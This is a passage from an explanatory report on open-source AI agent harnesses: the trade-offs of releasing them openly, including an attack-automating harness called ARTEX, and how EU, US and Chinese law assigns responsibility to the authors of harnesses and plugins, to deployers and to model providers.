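Small laboratories benefit because they can change a harness and publish the result without asking the vendor. Much of the research on how harnesses affect safety relies on this freedom.

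An open harness also makes its users less dependent on one model provider, because they can switch if it raises its prices, drops a model or wrongly closes an account. The ARTEX operator relied on the same freedom when switching away from Opus 5.5, and a publisher probably could not offer it to other users while withholding it from operators like this one.

The main argument against open release is that it cannot be reversed. ARTEX's developer withdrew it after less than three months in public, but it had already spread. Attackers also don't need the newest version, because many of their targets have old and simple weaknesses.

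The case for openness is stronger for a general harness than for software that automates whole attacks. Hu's survey alone included 67 open-source projects, so keeping one more private would hardly slow an attacker down, but it would prevent outsiders from inspecting and improving it. Developers of software that automates attacks could share it with known security teams first and see how much damage it can do, but they have to decide this before they publish the code.

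### Who is responsible under European law?

The attacker is primarily responsible for an attack. EU law also requires member states to punish people who distribute hacking tools, but only if the tool is designed or adapted mainly for certain computer crimes and the distributor intends people to use it for those crimes. A general harness would rarely meet that test. ARTEX comes closer to meeting it, but its developer says it was only for authorised testing.

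The EU's AI Act instead deals with who has to make AI systems safe before and during ordinary use. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, fall under the prohibited practices in Article 5, or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. One of those transparency rules is that people should know when they are talking to an AI system.

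A harness without a model is arguably a component, not a complete AI system. Under Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must normally sign an agreement with the system's provider to give it the information and help it needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model.

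If the online shop adapted its coding agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it would be giving a general system a new purpose that the Act classes as high-risk. It would then have to manage the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. DeepSeek would not have to sign an agreement with the shop about the free harness it supplies, so the shop would lose the right to demand help with that part of the system.

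These exemptions apply less clearly to a company that gives away a harness and sells the model behind it. Recital 103, which helps courts interpret the Act, says that components should not be exempt if their supplier charges for them or otherwise makes money from them, such as through related services or some uses of personal data. DeepSeek's harness is free and works with other companies' models, but it also brings customers to DeepSeek's paid service.

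Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. Makers of free, open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The transparency rules in Article 50 generally apply from 2 August 2026. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from the same date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so companies should not rely on the original date.

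The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices sold in the EU. It applies to free software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and it distinguishes two roles:

- A manufacturer develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It has to assess security risks, check the components it uses and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, it has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.
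- An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. It needs a documented security policy and must cooperate with the authorities. It also has more limited reporting duties and is exempt from the Act's fines.

Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The other main rules, including the article on stewards, apply from 11 December 2027. DeepSeek might count as a manufacturer because of its paid model service, while the OpenClaw Foundation looks more like a steward, but both classifications depend on how each organization operates. A hobbyist who publishes a free plugin and earns nothing from it would normally be neither.

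In outline, the two Acts divide responsibility like this:

| Role | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harness author | Few duties if the harness is free and open source, apart from the exceptions above | Manufacturer, steward or neither, depending on how it supplies the harness |
| Plugin author | Usually a component supplier, exempt from Article 25(4) if the plugin is free and open source | The same test as for the harness |
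| Distributor, such as a plugin registry | Duties mainly for high-risk systems | Hosting a free package does not by itself put it on the market |
| Deployer | Duties for high-risk uses and some transparency duties; may become a provider | Few if it only uses the software; a manufacturer if it sells a product built on it |
| Model provider | Duties for general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open ones | Depends on whether the model is part of a product |

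Neither Act makes an author responsible for every crime someone commits with the software. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly protects users from security flaws in products, including those that let a malicious plugin do more damage. It barely covers cases where a user turns a secure harness against someone else.

Separate rules govern compensation for harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds a faulty open-source plugin into a product it sells can be liable for the harm the plugin causes, and the MIT licence's disclaimer would not protect the company against an injured consumer.

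### Do American and Chinese rules cover harnesses?

The United States seems to have no federal law specific to agent harnesses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who break into computers, whatever software they use. It can also apply to people who conspire with them, but publishing a general tool is not enough to show a conspiracy. Export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download, apart from some encryption software.

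State laws vary more. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it doesn't apply to a company that only makes a harness. A broader California law, in force since the same month, prevents anyone sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law could apply to the author of a harness or plugin, although the injured person would still have to prove the rest of the case.

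China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal use must act, for example by restricting or ending the service, and must keep records and report it. The rules apply to DeepSeek's public model service but don't seem to cover someone who runs a downloaded harness and model privately.

Other Chinese laws can apply to the harness itself. Since 2021, companies that supply software in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. In serious cases, the Criminal Law also punishes people who supply programs made specially for breaking into computers, or who supply other programs knowing that the recipient will use them for that purpose. A developer who kept supplying an attack harness to a customer after learning of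 the customer's crimes would therefore face much greater legal risk than one who published a general coding agent.
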